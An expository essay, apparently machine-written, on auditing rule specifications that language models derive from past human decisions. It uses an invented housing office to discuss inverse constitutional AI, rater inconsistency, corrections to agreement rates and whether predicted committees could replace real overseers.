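# Auditing machine-written specifications of human judgement

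## What a machine-written specification of human judgement is

A specification of human judgement is a written statement, in ordinary or formal language, of how to decide cases of a given kind. Benefit manuals and marking schemes are examples. Until recently people wrote all such specifications, but a language model can now read a body of past decisions, along with any reasons and values the deciders recorded, and write rules that should lead to the same decisions. The deciders did not write these rules about their own judgement, so someone has to check whether the rules describe that judgement correctly.

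Imagine a housing office that keeps a waiting list with a closing date for applications. (The office is invented, and so is every number about it.) Its officers may waive the closing date for late applicants in hardship, and no manual tells them what hardship is. A language model has read 2,000 of their past decisions, each with the officer's reasons, and has written a specification of 120 clauses. A clause is the smallest part of a specification that people can accept or reject by itself. Three of them read:

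- Clause 14. If the applicant was in hospital on the closing date and applied within 30 days of leaving, waive the deadline.
- Clause 57. If the online form failed on the closing date, treat the applicant like one whose paper form went missing in the post.
- Clause 103. Where a waiver would move a punctual household down the list, give the late household's need more weight than the punctual household's place.

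They have very different support, although they look alike. Clause 14 describes what officers do, so anyone with access to the files can check it. The files contain 63 such applicants, and officers waived the deadline for 61 of them (invented figures).

Clause 57 extends the officers' practice to a new kind of case. The office opened its online form after the last of the 2,000 decisions, so no officer had ever ruled on a failed online submission. The model drew an analogy with lost post. The analogy may be good, but an officer could reasonably think that someone who leaves an online form to the final evening takes a risk that someone who posts a form a week early does not.

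Clause 103 ranks two values, need and fairness to those who applied on time. The files show officers granting waivers that took places from punctual households, though the officers may never have seen which households lost out. Even if they had, what they did would not settle whether need should come first. The clause depends on a normative assumption, a premise about what ought to count, which no record of behaviour can confirm or refute. A reviewer reading the 120 clauses cannot tell from the wording which sort each one is.

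### Why have a machine write it

The plainest reason is the volume of documents. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a paper on policymaking, lists among the uses of language models finding patterns across more documents than a team could read and presenting them in a form that people can review.

The volume of decisions would matter less if they came with reasons. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dataset of choices records what people decided but not why. A page of rules gives readers reasons they can argue with, which a statistical model fitted to the same choices may not do even if it predicts the next choice well.

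A short model of caseworkers' decisions can make them easier to question, but it reproduces them imperfectly. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) studied first-time entrants to homeless services in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, when caseworkers had no explicit formula for deciding who got which service. The study fitted decision trees, which are chains of simple questions, with at most four levels. The short trees reached an AUC of 0.87 for transitional housing, the more intensive of the two main services, and 0.76 for emergency shelter. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a household that got the service above one that did not; guessing gives 0.5.) The tree for transitional housing used the sex of the head of household, income, age and earlier calls to a hotline. Anyone who reads it can ask why a poor man of 22 and an equally poor woman of 22 might get different answers.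 Reading thousands of separate files would be unlikely to prompt that question.

Larger models that nobody could read as rules did better, at 0.94 and 0.95, so the caseworkers were consistent in ways the short trees missed. The researchers estimated that households placed in transitional housing against the tree's prediction would gain more from the housing than households picked at random, but these estimates come from their own predictive models and deserve some caution. A specification short enough to read may therefore leave out some of the caseworkers' best judgement.

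The closest real counterpart to the housing office is SF Express, a logistics company where auditors decide who is liable for damaged goods. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how software recorded two expert auditors there at their screens, a model turned the recordings into 476 usable decision records, and a language model distilled those into 62 rules in plain text. The first draft of the rules was close to useless. Five language models chose the right action 69.2% of the time on average with the rules and 70.3% without them, a difference too small to be meaningful.

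Part of the trouble was that the experts used some knowledge without noticing. For example, a reviewer's comment that began with "C:" meant that the reviewer was reassigning liability and so approving the request, but this convention wasn't documented. The team found such conventions only by going through the errors and grouping them by cause, over eight rounds. They report that an automated version of this correction costs $5 to $10 a cycle, compared with about 70 hours of expert time, which largely explains why companies want machines to do it. The gain in accuracy is harder to judge. After 22 days of daily correction, a program that applied the rules agreed with the human auditors on 77.3% of 1,462 held-out cases, while approving every case would have scored 76.6%. Unlike blanket approval, though, the program caught some of the cases that the auditors rejected.

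### One method, step by step

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for producing a machine-written specification in enough detail to follow. In Constitutional AI, a training method, developers write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a model uses it to give feedback on answers. The inverse problem is to work out the principles from the feedback.

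The raw material is pairs. Each entry holds two answers to the same question and a human choice between them. The housing files come one at a time, so the office would first have to put them into pairs, say a request that officers granted next to one they refused. The aim is then to find a list *c* of at most *n* principles that solves

$$\max_{c}\ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad \text{subject to } |c|\le n,$$

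where *p_o* stands for the original human choices and *p_M(c)* for the choices that a language model *M* makes when it has the list in front of it. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two coincide. The reading model *M* sits inside the formula, so the score belongs to the list and its reader together; Clifford and colleagues later showed that a list of principles does not by itself fix the decisions.

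First, a model receives one pair at a time, together with the human choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice. A typical principle is "select the more polite output". By default, the model generates several principles from each of two different prompts, which produces both general and narrow ones. After a few hundred pairs, many of the principles are near-copies of each other.

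To remove them, a program converts each principle into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, groups principles with similar numbers, and keeps one from each group at random. This is a sensible way to shorten the list, but it can lose important distinctions. "Waive the deadline after a hospital stay" and "waive the deadline after an unplanned hospital stay" could easily fall in the same group, and the program might discard the one limited to unplanned stays.

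The program then tests the surviving principles. For every pair, a model marks which answer each principle favours, or marks the principle as irrelevant to the pair. The program compares these votes with the human choices and counts how many each principle got right and wrong. It drops principles that do not help and, by default, those that bear on fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top *n*. When Findeis and colleagues left out testing and selection, results fell on every dataset they tried, and by more than when they left out any other step.

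The default threshold of 10% suits a short list of general preferences, but it is far too high for the housing office. The office's 63 hospital cases are about 3% of its 2,000 decisions (invented figures), so the default would probably delete clause 14, the best-supported of the three clauses above. A specification with 120 clauses needs a much lower threshold, which means accepting some principles that only a few cases support.

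In the last step, a model receives the finished list and a new set of pairs without the human choices, and tries to reconstruct those choices.

The 2024 results are dated, since they came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, but the design of the experiments is still instructive. Findeis and colleagues first built datasets from known rules, such as a preference for cats over dogs and for lemon over raspberry ice cream, and the method often recovered something close to those rules. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four human annotators. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as well without a list as with one, because its default judgements already resembled theirs, so high agreement gave no evidence that the list was any good. They therefore reversed all the human choices and repeated the experiment. On the reversed data, GPT-4o agreed 27% of the time without a list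 and 66% with a list extracted from just 65 pairs, a gain that must have come from the list.

Newer models have not changed the figure much. Across three datasets and six models, Clifford and colleagues found that a language model given the extracted principles reconstructed 64.5% of held-out choices, and 65.5% after they improved the principles. Guessing would give 50%. The result shows that a readable list can leave much unexplained, but it doesn't set a ceiling for what a current system could do with housing files and written reasons. The models they used were small or already old when the paper appeared, and people's choices between two chatbot answers are noisy.

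Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds principles that correlate with people's choices but cannot establish that anyone used them. Several different lists may fit the same data equally well. Some of their lists included principles favouring wordy or redundant answers, which the annotators probably never had in mind. Such a principle could be a mistake in the list or an accurate description of a bad habit, and it is impossible to tell which from the data alone, though asking the annotators might help. The team's software displays a warning about misinterpretation every time it produces a constitution.

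### Scoring rubrics

Most people who work with language models will have seen a machine-written specification in another form, the scoring rubric. A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into criteria that a reader can mark as pass or fail, and gives each a weight. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of 5 for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. The score is the weight of the criteria an answer passes divided by the total weight. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that fails only the major one scores 6 out of 9. Developers use such scores to compare models and as rewards in training, mostly on tasks without an answer key.

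Experts write better rubrics, but a dataset of expert-written rubrics can take hundreds of physicians or bankers to produce. Language models now generate most rubrics in use, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). But in *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that judging was 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with machine-written ones.

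Unlike the housing office's specification, a rubric can be produced without using any human choices, as the Rubricon procedure shows. A model drafts five rubrics for a task, and a program keeps the draft whose criteria best separate the answers of a stronger model from those of a weaker one. Further steps add missing criteria and delete any that the weaker model passes clearly more often than the stronger one. The procedure therefore uses the strength of a model as a proxy for the quality of its answers. Human experts are involved only at the end, when the researchers compare the resulting scores with those from expert rubrics. Rubricon's scores tracked the experts' more closely than those of rival methods did. But because a rubric made this way does not summarise anyone's decisions, only checks of this sort can support the claim that it states human judgement.

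### Match, obedience and popularity

People who ask whether a specification is "good" may be asking whether it matches the judgement of the people it describes, whether an AI system obeys it, or whether it is popular. A specification can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

Suppose that the officers allow 30 days from the end of medical treatment, but the model mistakenly wrote clause 14 as 30 days from leaving hospital. A program could apply the clause without error, an engineer could prove mathematically that the program always will, and residents might like the clause because it is simple and sounds humane. The clause would still misdescribe how the officers decide, and applicants who left hospital early and continued treatment at home would lose waivers that the officers would have given them.

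Research on whether models follow a specification takes its text as given. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 16 models from six developers complied with the published behaviour guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using test prompts written from those guidelines and language models as graders. When each of the three companies' models both answered and graded, adherence ranged from 64% for Google to about 82% for Anthropic.

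A clause's popularity has no bearing on whether it accurately describes the policy the officers have. Popularity is a matter for surveys and elections, and an unpopular clause may be a good reason to change the office's policy. Popularity and accuracy are distinct even when the judgement is the public's own, since people can like the sound of a rule but dislike its results in actual cases.

The kind of audit described here concerns only match. An overseer is a person or body whose judgement the specification should state and who may reject the specification. In the housing office, the officers are the overseers.

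An officer reviews the application of a man who applied 19 days late after an operation, and she waives the deadline. Her decision on this one case is a verdict. It is a blind verdict if she gives it before she has seen the specification or its answer for the case. A clerk or a program, called the executor, then applies the specification's 120 clauses to the same file and returns a decision. The agreement rate is the share of files on which the specification, as applied by a named executor, gives the same decision as the overseer.

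The officer may give different verdicts if she sees the same files again some months later. Her self-agreement is the share of files on which her two verdicts match. They might differ on a file because she first decided it late on a Friday with the medical letter missing. Her settled verdict is the one she would give with the relevant facts, enough time and no pressure, and it may differ from any verdict recorded in the files.

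She can also endorse clause 14, which means reading it and stating that it is right. Endorsing a clause takes little effort, so an auditor may want to know how carefully she reads. The auditor can test this with planted errors, which are faults deliberately added to the specification to measure how many of them reviewers catch.

A document is auditable if people could check it, and audited once named people have checked it and recorded what they found. Writers on machine-made rules often go no further than calling the rules auditable. Zha and colleagues have good reason to call theirs auditable, because the rules are in plain text and anyone can compare one version with the next. The housing specification was auditable in the same sense as soon as the model produced it. If two officers now check clauses 1 to 40 against the files, sign their names, and note that clause 14 counts its 30 days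 from the wrong date, those 40 clauses are audited, including clause 14. The other 80 are still only auditable. (All figures are invented.)

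## Deciding whose judgement the specification must match, and under what conditions

In the housing office the overseers are the officers, but the office still has to choose which officers. Eleven of them made the 2,000 decisions, and four have since left (invented figures), so the specification could state the judgement of all eleven or only of the seven the office can still question. The office also has to choose the conditions under which an officer's verdict counts, because the same officer may decide the same file differently when she is tired, has an hour to spare, or has just heard a colleague's thoughts on it. The officers may also disagree with each other, which becomes pressing when the office accepts or rejects the whole document. An auditor who skips these choices can still calculate an agreement rate, but won't know whose judgement the specification agrees with, or under what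 conditions.

### One file and five standards

In an invented example, a woman applied 24 days late and wrote that she had been looking after her father since his stroke. The officer reached her file at the end of the day, after deciding 30 others. The officer found no medical proof and refused the application, and that refusal is the recorded verdict.

Three months later, an auditor gives her the same papers without her old decision. This time she waives the deadline, because she finds the applicant's account believable. She can't say why she reads the papers differently.

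The auditor then obtains the missing hospital letter and gives the officer an hour to review the case with no queue. According to the letter, the father came home after four days and a nurse visited daily from then on. The officer concludes that the applicant had time to fill in a form, and her settled verdict is to refuse. This matches the recorded verdict only by luck, since she first refused because there was no letter and now refuses because of the letter's contents. A model that had learned "refuse without medical proof" from this file would have learned the wrong rule, even though the recorded verdict was correct.

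Next, a colleague points out that the office allows people 30 days after their own hospital stay, and that a daughter nursing her father may be no more able to deal with forms than a patient. The officer finds this persuasive and waives the deadline.

Finally, the specification could be meant to match what the officer would decide if she knew the circumstances of every household on the list, had unlimited time and had lost all her prejudices, but nobody knows what that would be.

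The recorded verdict is already available, and it is the one applicants had to accept. For the four officers who left, it is the only verdict the office will ever have. Asking an officer to judge the same case again takes little effort, but the second verdict is no better as a standard than the first, because it is the same kind of verdict. It is useful mainly because comparing the two shows how consistent the officer is.

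An officer's settled verdict, the one she reaches with the relevant documents and enough time, is closest to what people usually mean by her judgement. If she says she would have decided differently with a missing letter in front of her, she no longer stands by her earlier decision, and a specification that reproduced it would not match her view. But someone has to find the missing documents and give her time to review them, so the office can collect settled verdicts only for a sample of files.

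A verdict given after hearing arguments reflects more thought, but it also depends on who argued and in what order. The officer might have stood by her refusal if another colleague had spoken first about the household that would lose its place. An office that wants this standard should decide beforehand who will argue each side. Otherwise it may measure how persuasive the colleagues are.

The idealised self appeals to people who want a specification to correct the officers' blind spots as well as their slips. The essay *value learning in the absence of ground truth* describes one version, HCH, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed. In HCH, the right answer to a question is the one a person would give if she could consult a question-answering system whose own answers are defined the same way. The essay notes that this recursion has no obvious point at which it would reach a concrete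 answer. A more practical problem for an audit is that nobody can interview an idealised officer. Whoever wrote clause 103 could claim that a wiser officer would accept it, and the real officers could not refute him.

The same essay also suggests that values shift so much with context that there may be no single correct set to find. Leaving a party early is usually fine, for instance, but perhaps not if it's your sister's bachelorette party. This is a serious objection to any search for the officers' values in general, but a weaker one to seeking a settled verdict on one file, because the file supplies the context. Some files, though, may be so finely balanced that the officer is still undecided after careful thought.

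For most audits, the settled verdict is the most defensible target, provided the office writes down the conditions before anyone collects verdicts. The office might require the complete file, including late letters, at least 20 minutes per file, no more than eight files a day, and no sight of the specification or the old decision. It should also let the officer answer that she has no view.

### Why the recorded verdict is a poor standard

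Recorded verdicts are obviously flawed because officers gave them under poor conditions. The officers had queues and incomplete papers, and their form had only two boxes, so an officer with no opinion still had to tick one. The written reasons help less than one might hope, because people leave out what they take for granted, as the auditors at SF Express did in their "C:" comments.

A less obvious fault is that a person may give a verdict without having a judgement for it to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that such people would rate highly. The paper draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many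 people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Later researchers found that answers change greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several explanations for an inconsistent answer. The person may hold no view and answer to be cooperative (a non-attitude), or may form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind (a constructed preference). The person may also have misread the task, or have a real view that they have not fully worked out.

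The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets where the same people had rated similar things on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a request to a chatbot was. A program picked out pairs of items with similar meaning that one person had rated, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (about 20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (about 36%). The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret on its own because some of the paired requests differed in how harmful they were.

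The researchers then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the person had twice rated an identical answer to the same prompt from the same model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unformed view.

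The 57% figure covers only 44 cases, all of them inconsistent to begin with, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The labels are also the researchers' own interpretations. They assumed nobody could have a real preference about an exchange of greetings, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Of the four cases about contested values, they classed three as constructed preferences and one as the unformed view.

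For the housing office, constructed preferences are probably the bigger worry. Officers are trained and know that their decisions matter, so few will decide at random. But an officer judging hardship could reach different answers depending on which detail of the file she notices first.

PluriHarms gives more direct evidence that wording can change a person's judgement. The researchers judged that three of its pairs made the same request in different words, yet in 16.7% of 281 comparisons the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. The widest gap was between two requests for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person scored the version about overriding "boron control systems" at 100 and the version about "manipulating boron levels" at 0. A 100-point difference is hard to justify, even if the two requests are not identical.

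Inconsistent raters also reached different conclusions from the others. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's classification of 18.6% of the prompts. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better model. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that enough careless verdicts will cancel out.

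### Correcting for an inconsistent overseer

If an officer's recorded verdicts sometimes differ from her settled ones, even a perfect specification will disagree with some of the recorded verdicts. An auditor can estimate the number of these disagreements as long as the differences are random.

Suppose that there are only two possible decisions, waive and refuse, and that each verdict departs from the officer's settled verdict with probability *e*, independently of every other verdict. Two verdicts on the same file then match if neither departs or if both do, so her self-agreement *s* is

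$$s=(1-e)^2+e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}.$$

If she agrees with herself on 90% of files, *e* is about 5.3%. A specification that gave her settled verdict every time would match only about 94.7% of her single verdicts.

Now let *q* be the share of files on which the specification gives the settled verdict. It matches a single verdict either when it is right and she did not depart, or when it is wrong and she departed in the same direction. The observed agreement rate *a* is therefore

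$$a=q(1-e)+(1-q)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{a-e}{1-2e}.$$

With 90% self-agreement, an observed rate of 88% implies that the specification agrees with about 92.5% of her settled verdicts. The same 88% would mean something quite different for a steadier or a more erratic officer:

| Self-agreement | Chance that one verdict departs | Highest possible agreement rate | Agreement with settled verdicts if the observed rate is 88% |
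|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 99.1% |

The last row shows why auditors should use the correction carefully. The specification looks better when officers do worse on the second asking, so a supplier paid according to the corrected figure would profit from careless retests. The auditor should always report the uncorrected figure as well. If self-agreement were 75%, the highest possible rate would be 85.4%, and an observed 88% would suggest either sampling error or a violated assumption.

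Self-agreement is also an estimate. If an officer decides 200 files again and reaches the same decision on 180 of them (invented figures), her true rate of self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. The 92.5% could then be anywhere from about 90.5% to 94.8%, and that range does not account for uncertainty in the 88%.

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents face the same difficulty, and many of them divide the model's rate of agreement with people by the people's rate of agreement with their own earlier answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey as that person would. The model matched the person's answer 68.85% of the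 time. When the people answered again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives what Park and colleagues call a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

This ratio is useful, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that the model got right. In the housing office the ratio would be 88 divided by 90, or 0.98, although the specification agrees with only 92.5% of the officer's settled verdicts. A perfect specification would score 1.05. A ratio of 1 means that the specification matches her settled verdicts as often as one more ordinary verdict from her would, which is 94.7% of the time under the assumptions above.

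In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 5.5, giving it people's other survey answers as well as their interviews. For 200 of the participants, the model matched 73% of their answers, while the participants themselves reproduced 80%, a ratio of about 0.91. For personality scores, the revision also uses Spearman's correction, which divides a correlation by the square root of the measurements' reliability. The formula for *q* does the same for verdicts, if agreement is measured by how far it exceeds 50%. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of this kind. The researchers have released their code and aggregate results, so outsiders can check much of the work.

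### When the errors are systematic

The correction depends on independence, and in an office there are many ways to lose it. Suppose that an officer is always harder on applicants who quarrel with the reception staff, although on reflection she would call the quarrel irrelevant. Suppose also that this changes her verdict on 10% of files and that she is otherwise perfectly steady. She'll show the same hardness on the second asking, so her self-agreement will be 100% and the formula will put *e* at zero. A specification that states her settled verdicts will then score 90%, while one that copies her irritation will score 100%. Asking her again can't reveal the problem, and a model that learned from her files may well have picked up the irritation. (Whether such a pattern is a bias at all, or something she values, is a separate matter that no file can decide.)

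Errors may also concentrate in the hard files. Suppose an officer is certain about four files in five and would toss a coin over the fifth. Her self-agreement is again 90%, because two coin tosses on the same file match half the time. But no specification could match more than 90% of her verdicts on average, which is below the 94.7% limit given by the formula. If a specification matched 88%, it would be right on 97.5% of the files she is certain about. On the others there may be no settled verdict to match. It therefore helps to report self-agreement separately for easy and hard files, and to count the files on which officers say they have no view.

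Wording can push many people the same way. In the reactor example from PluriHarms, the average score was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out over 91 people, so the 15-point gap is probably an effect of the wording. If a clerk who writes the summaries of housing files tends to call late applicants "disorganised", the officers could all lean towards refusal, and they would lean the same way if they read the same summaries again.

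The time between the two askings also matters. The officer may repeat herself after a week because she remembers the file, but after two years she may have changed her mind. Park and colleagues compared their two-week figures with estimates from surveys that questioned the same people every two years. People were more consistent over two weeks on 108 of the 131 comparable questions. The lower figures over two years may reflect new opinions as well as careless answers.

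Studies of who should receive a donated kidney show that this difficulty extends to life-and-death choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people on ten occasions over two weeks which of two patients should get the one available kidney. People's answers were unstable, even though the patients' relevant features stayed the same and only the order of presentation varied. The researchers concluded that an AI tool that relies on a model of people's moral preferences might make decisions that don't fit their moral values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also repeated kidney scenarios across sessions. It found that preferences changed in different ways from person to person, and that these changes call for different responses from whoever trains an AI system on them.

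An auditor has reason to ask about some files more than twice, because the formula would treat both a change of policy and uncertainty as noise. An officer who refuses twice and then waives three times may have changed her policy, in which case only the later verdicts should count. An officer who goes back and forth is more likely to be unsure.

A model can also lack a tendency that people have. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used several language models to predict how particular people would answer questions, given their earlier answers to others. The models were 67.8% to 72.0% accurate over 17 tasks, but they did badly at reproducing some well-known human departures from textbook reasoning. In one vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, which psychologists attribute to a tendency to judge harm from acting more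 harshly than harm from doing nothing. In five simulated populations, the refusal rate was between 0.2% and 9.4%. A language model that predicts what officers would decide may likewise make their reasoning look closer to the textbook than it is. An auditor who treats such predictions as the officers' settled verdicts may then check the specification against judgements the officers would not make.

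### Whether a predicted committee could replace a real one

As models improve, it will be tempting to predict people's settled verdicts rather than collect them. The main disagreement appears in an online exchange about a blog post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind on giving human raters AI assistance. In the post, they argued that people would probably always have to confirm that AI systems act on human values, because people are by definition more accurate than AI about those values.

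A commenter whom Sophie Bridgers addresses as Charlie objected that people's answers don't directly reveal some underlying truth. People answer differently in different contexts, and they sometimes reject their own answers when someone asks how such questions should be decided. Replying for her co-authors, Bridgers agreed that people can be wrong about their own values when they are hurried or badly informed. She claimed that an action can't accord with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. She suggested that selected and trained people could deliberate over a series of questions. An AI system would then draft a constitution from their answers and show how it would apply to various scenarios. The people would criticise the draft, and the system could challenge criticisms that contradicted their earlier answers. The housing specification could go through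 a similar process.

Charlie thought that making people more accurate was doomed as a main plan. He argued that people are inconsistent even in calm surroundings, and that their conclusions depend on accidents such as what they have read. Some might also regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human. He preferred to look for an account of human values that holds up despite the inconsistency. He added that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposal is itself a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its response. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. He also thought that a real committee would be easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

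Bridgers answered by asking how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. She argued that finding out requires some human input, though people could do less once the system had passed the test. They would still have to check it from time to time, because values change and a system might behave differently in use than in training.

Charlie's point is hard to fault if predictions always match the committee's answers, because meetings would then produce no new information about those answers. But an auditor needs real committees to establish that the predictions do match. For example, the office could have a model predict a panel's verdicts on 500 files, then pick 50 at random and convene the panel to judge them (the figures are invented). Close agreement would justify fewer meetings on files of the same kind. It would be much weaker evidence about failed online forms, on which no panel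 had ever ruled.

Predicting a committee's conclusions still requires choosing conditions. If those conclusions depend on what the committee has read, someone has to choose the reading for the predicted committee too. Charlie might reply that the model should predict the committee under many different conditions and keep the verdicts it reaches under most of them. That's reasonable, but someone would still have to decide which conditions to include and how much each should count.

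Current simulations fall short of what his argument requires. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, simulations given only people's demographic details agreed with those people 61% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, so their predictions were mostly not specific to the person. When simulations were given interviews and survey answers, they agreed with the people 73% of the time and with the no-information simulation 64% of the time. A predicted committee would therefore need detailed material from its members. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a later paper from the DeepMind team, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how to combine human and AI judgement on fact-checking. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on what the raters think, so that experiment can't settle an argument about values.

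Even a perfect prediction would lack the real officers' power to say no. Suppose a model predicts that the officers would accept clause 103 if they met to discuss it. If the prediction is correct, the office has learned something about its officers, but they have not yet accepted the clause. They could still reject it for a reason that occurs to them only at the meeting, which would show that the prediction was wrong.

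## Putting the specification into a form that can be checked

The officers can reject clause 103 only if they can see it as a separate clause, know what supports it, and know what would happen without it. A language model's first draft may combine two policies in one sentence, mix findings from the files with guesses, and leave unclear what happens when two rules fit the same file. Someone has to fix these problems before the officers start reviewing, and some of the fixes can change verdicts.

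### Splitting the text into clauses

Suppose the model's draft contains the sentence "Waive the deadline for applicants who fled violence at home or had a sick child." An officer who agrees about violence but wants to know how sick the child was can neither accept nor reject the whole sentence. It has to be split into two clauses so that the officer can judge each one separately.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, did similar work on OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They count a statement as a rule only if it prescribes behaviour in a situation specific enough for someone to judge compliance. "The assistant may refuse" is a rule because it gives permission, but "the assistant may encounter errors" isn't, because it only describes a possibility. Definitions, explanations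 and worked examples aren't rules either, but they stay attached to the rules they help interpret. A condition that narrows a rule stays part of that rule, while a passage that permits something otherwise forbidden becomes a separate rule.

For each rule, the team recorded its place in the text, its authority, the situation it applies to and the behaviour it requires. OpenAI had already marked 279 passages with codes, and the team's AI coding agent marked 126 more, for a total of 405 rules. Without these additions, the team would have missed almost a third of the rules. A program then checked that every marked passage had produced exactly one rule.

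Xie and colleagues usually keep a list of conditions together as one rule. The housing office should split lists more often, since its officers may accept some items and not others.

### Attaching cases and reasons

Each clause then needs a list of the files that support it and the files that go against it. The list for clause 14 should include all 63 hospital cases, because the two refusals may show where the clause stops applying. The officers' written reasons belong in the list too, since a decision alone can fit several unrelated rules.

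*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of choices between chatbot answers. A user complains, in nonsense words, of a "flurk" in his "glooben". One answer apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks him to rephrase in English. The other is longer and asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The annotator preferred the longer answer because of its tone. The shorter one seemed a little snarky, and its request for English seemed dismissive. Anyone who saw only the choice might instead infer a rule in favour of detail.

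Grounded Constitutional AI starts from the reasons people give for their choices, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI has a model guess them. First, a language model rewrites each reason as one or more general principles. A program then groups principles with similar meanings, using a similarity threshold instead of a fixed number of groups so that an unusual principle is more likely to survive. For each group, a language model summarises the five principles closest to the centre. Finally, the program scores the summaries by how well they predict the relevant choices and keeps the best.

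The method also uses people's general statements about how AI should behave. Bell and colleagues added this second source because a principle that every answer already follows will hardly ever explain why someone chose one answer over another. The housing files have the same gap. Officers presumably never ask which party a late applicant votes for, so 2,000 decisions would contain no trace of the rule against asking. The office could learn of such rules only from what officers say or write outside the files. General statements come with no choices to predict, so the program selects among them by how central they are, as a rough sign of consensus.

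Reasons are better evidence than choices alone, but they have weaknesses. An officer may decide first and then find a respectable reason. Rewriting a reason as a principle can also change its meaning. In one example from Bell and colleagues, an annotator found an answer "slightly better" partly because it offered a more detailed plan for explaining a topic. The resulting principle is to provide a clear and detailed plan or outline, which omits "slightly". Similarly, an officer's "just about enough, given the hospital letter" could become "waive if there is a hospital letter". The auditor should therefore attach the officer's original words to the clause, along with the model's summary.

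### Labelling each clause

The next step is to label each clause as a report of what officers do, an extension to cases they have never decided, or a ranking of values. The attached files are enough to determine most of the labels. Clause 14 is a report, clause 57 is an extension, and clause 103 is a ranking.

Many clauses are part report and part extension. Suppose clause 38 reads, "If a close relative died in the two weeks before the closing date, waive the deadline." In the files, officers waived the deadline when the death was 11 days or less before the closing date, refused when it was 25 days or more before, and had no cases in between. The files support a limit, but the model chose two weeks when three would have fit equally well. The waiver for recent deaths is a report, and the exact limit is an extension. An officer who sees only the label "report" could reasonably assume that the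 files support both.

Rankings can also be hard to spot because they can look like summaries of practice. In "Waive the deadline if the hardship is serious enough to justify the delay to others", the words "serious enough" leave the whole comparison between late and punctual households to whoever applies the clause. A language model can propose the labels, but a person should compare them with the files. Labelling a ranking as a report is worse than labelling a report as a ranking, because officers may then accept the ranking based on files that cannot settle it.

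### Stating which clause wins

A man went into hospital three days before the closing date, left three days after it, and applied 12 days later. His daughter had held written authority to deal with the council for him since the year before. Two more invented clauses apply to his file alongside clause 14:

- Clause 52. If the application is less than three weeks late and the applicant has never missed a closing date before, waive the deadline.
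- Clause 71. If someone had authority to apply for the applicant throughout the application period, refuse.

Clauses 14 and 52 lead to a waiver and clause 71 leads to a refusal, so an executor that counts clauses would waive the deadline by two to one. Another executor might follow whichever applicable clause has the best record. Clause 14 matches 61 of its 63 files, and clause 71 matches all 29 of its own (invented figures). If clause 52 has a worse record than either, this executor would refuse. A language model given all 120 clauses and left to decide could produce either result.

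Counting is also a problem because an editor who overlooks a duplicate clause can change the verdict without changing any policy. If the draft also contained a near-copy of clause 71, such as "If a relative was authorised to apply, refuse", the count would be two against two.

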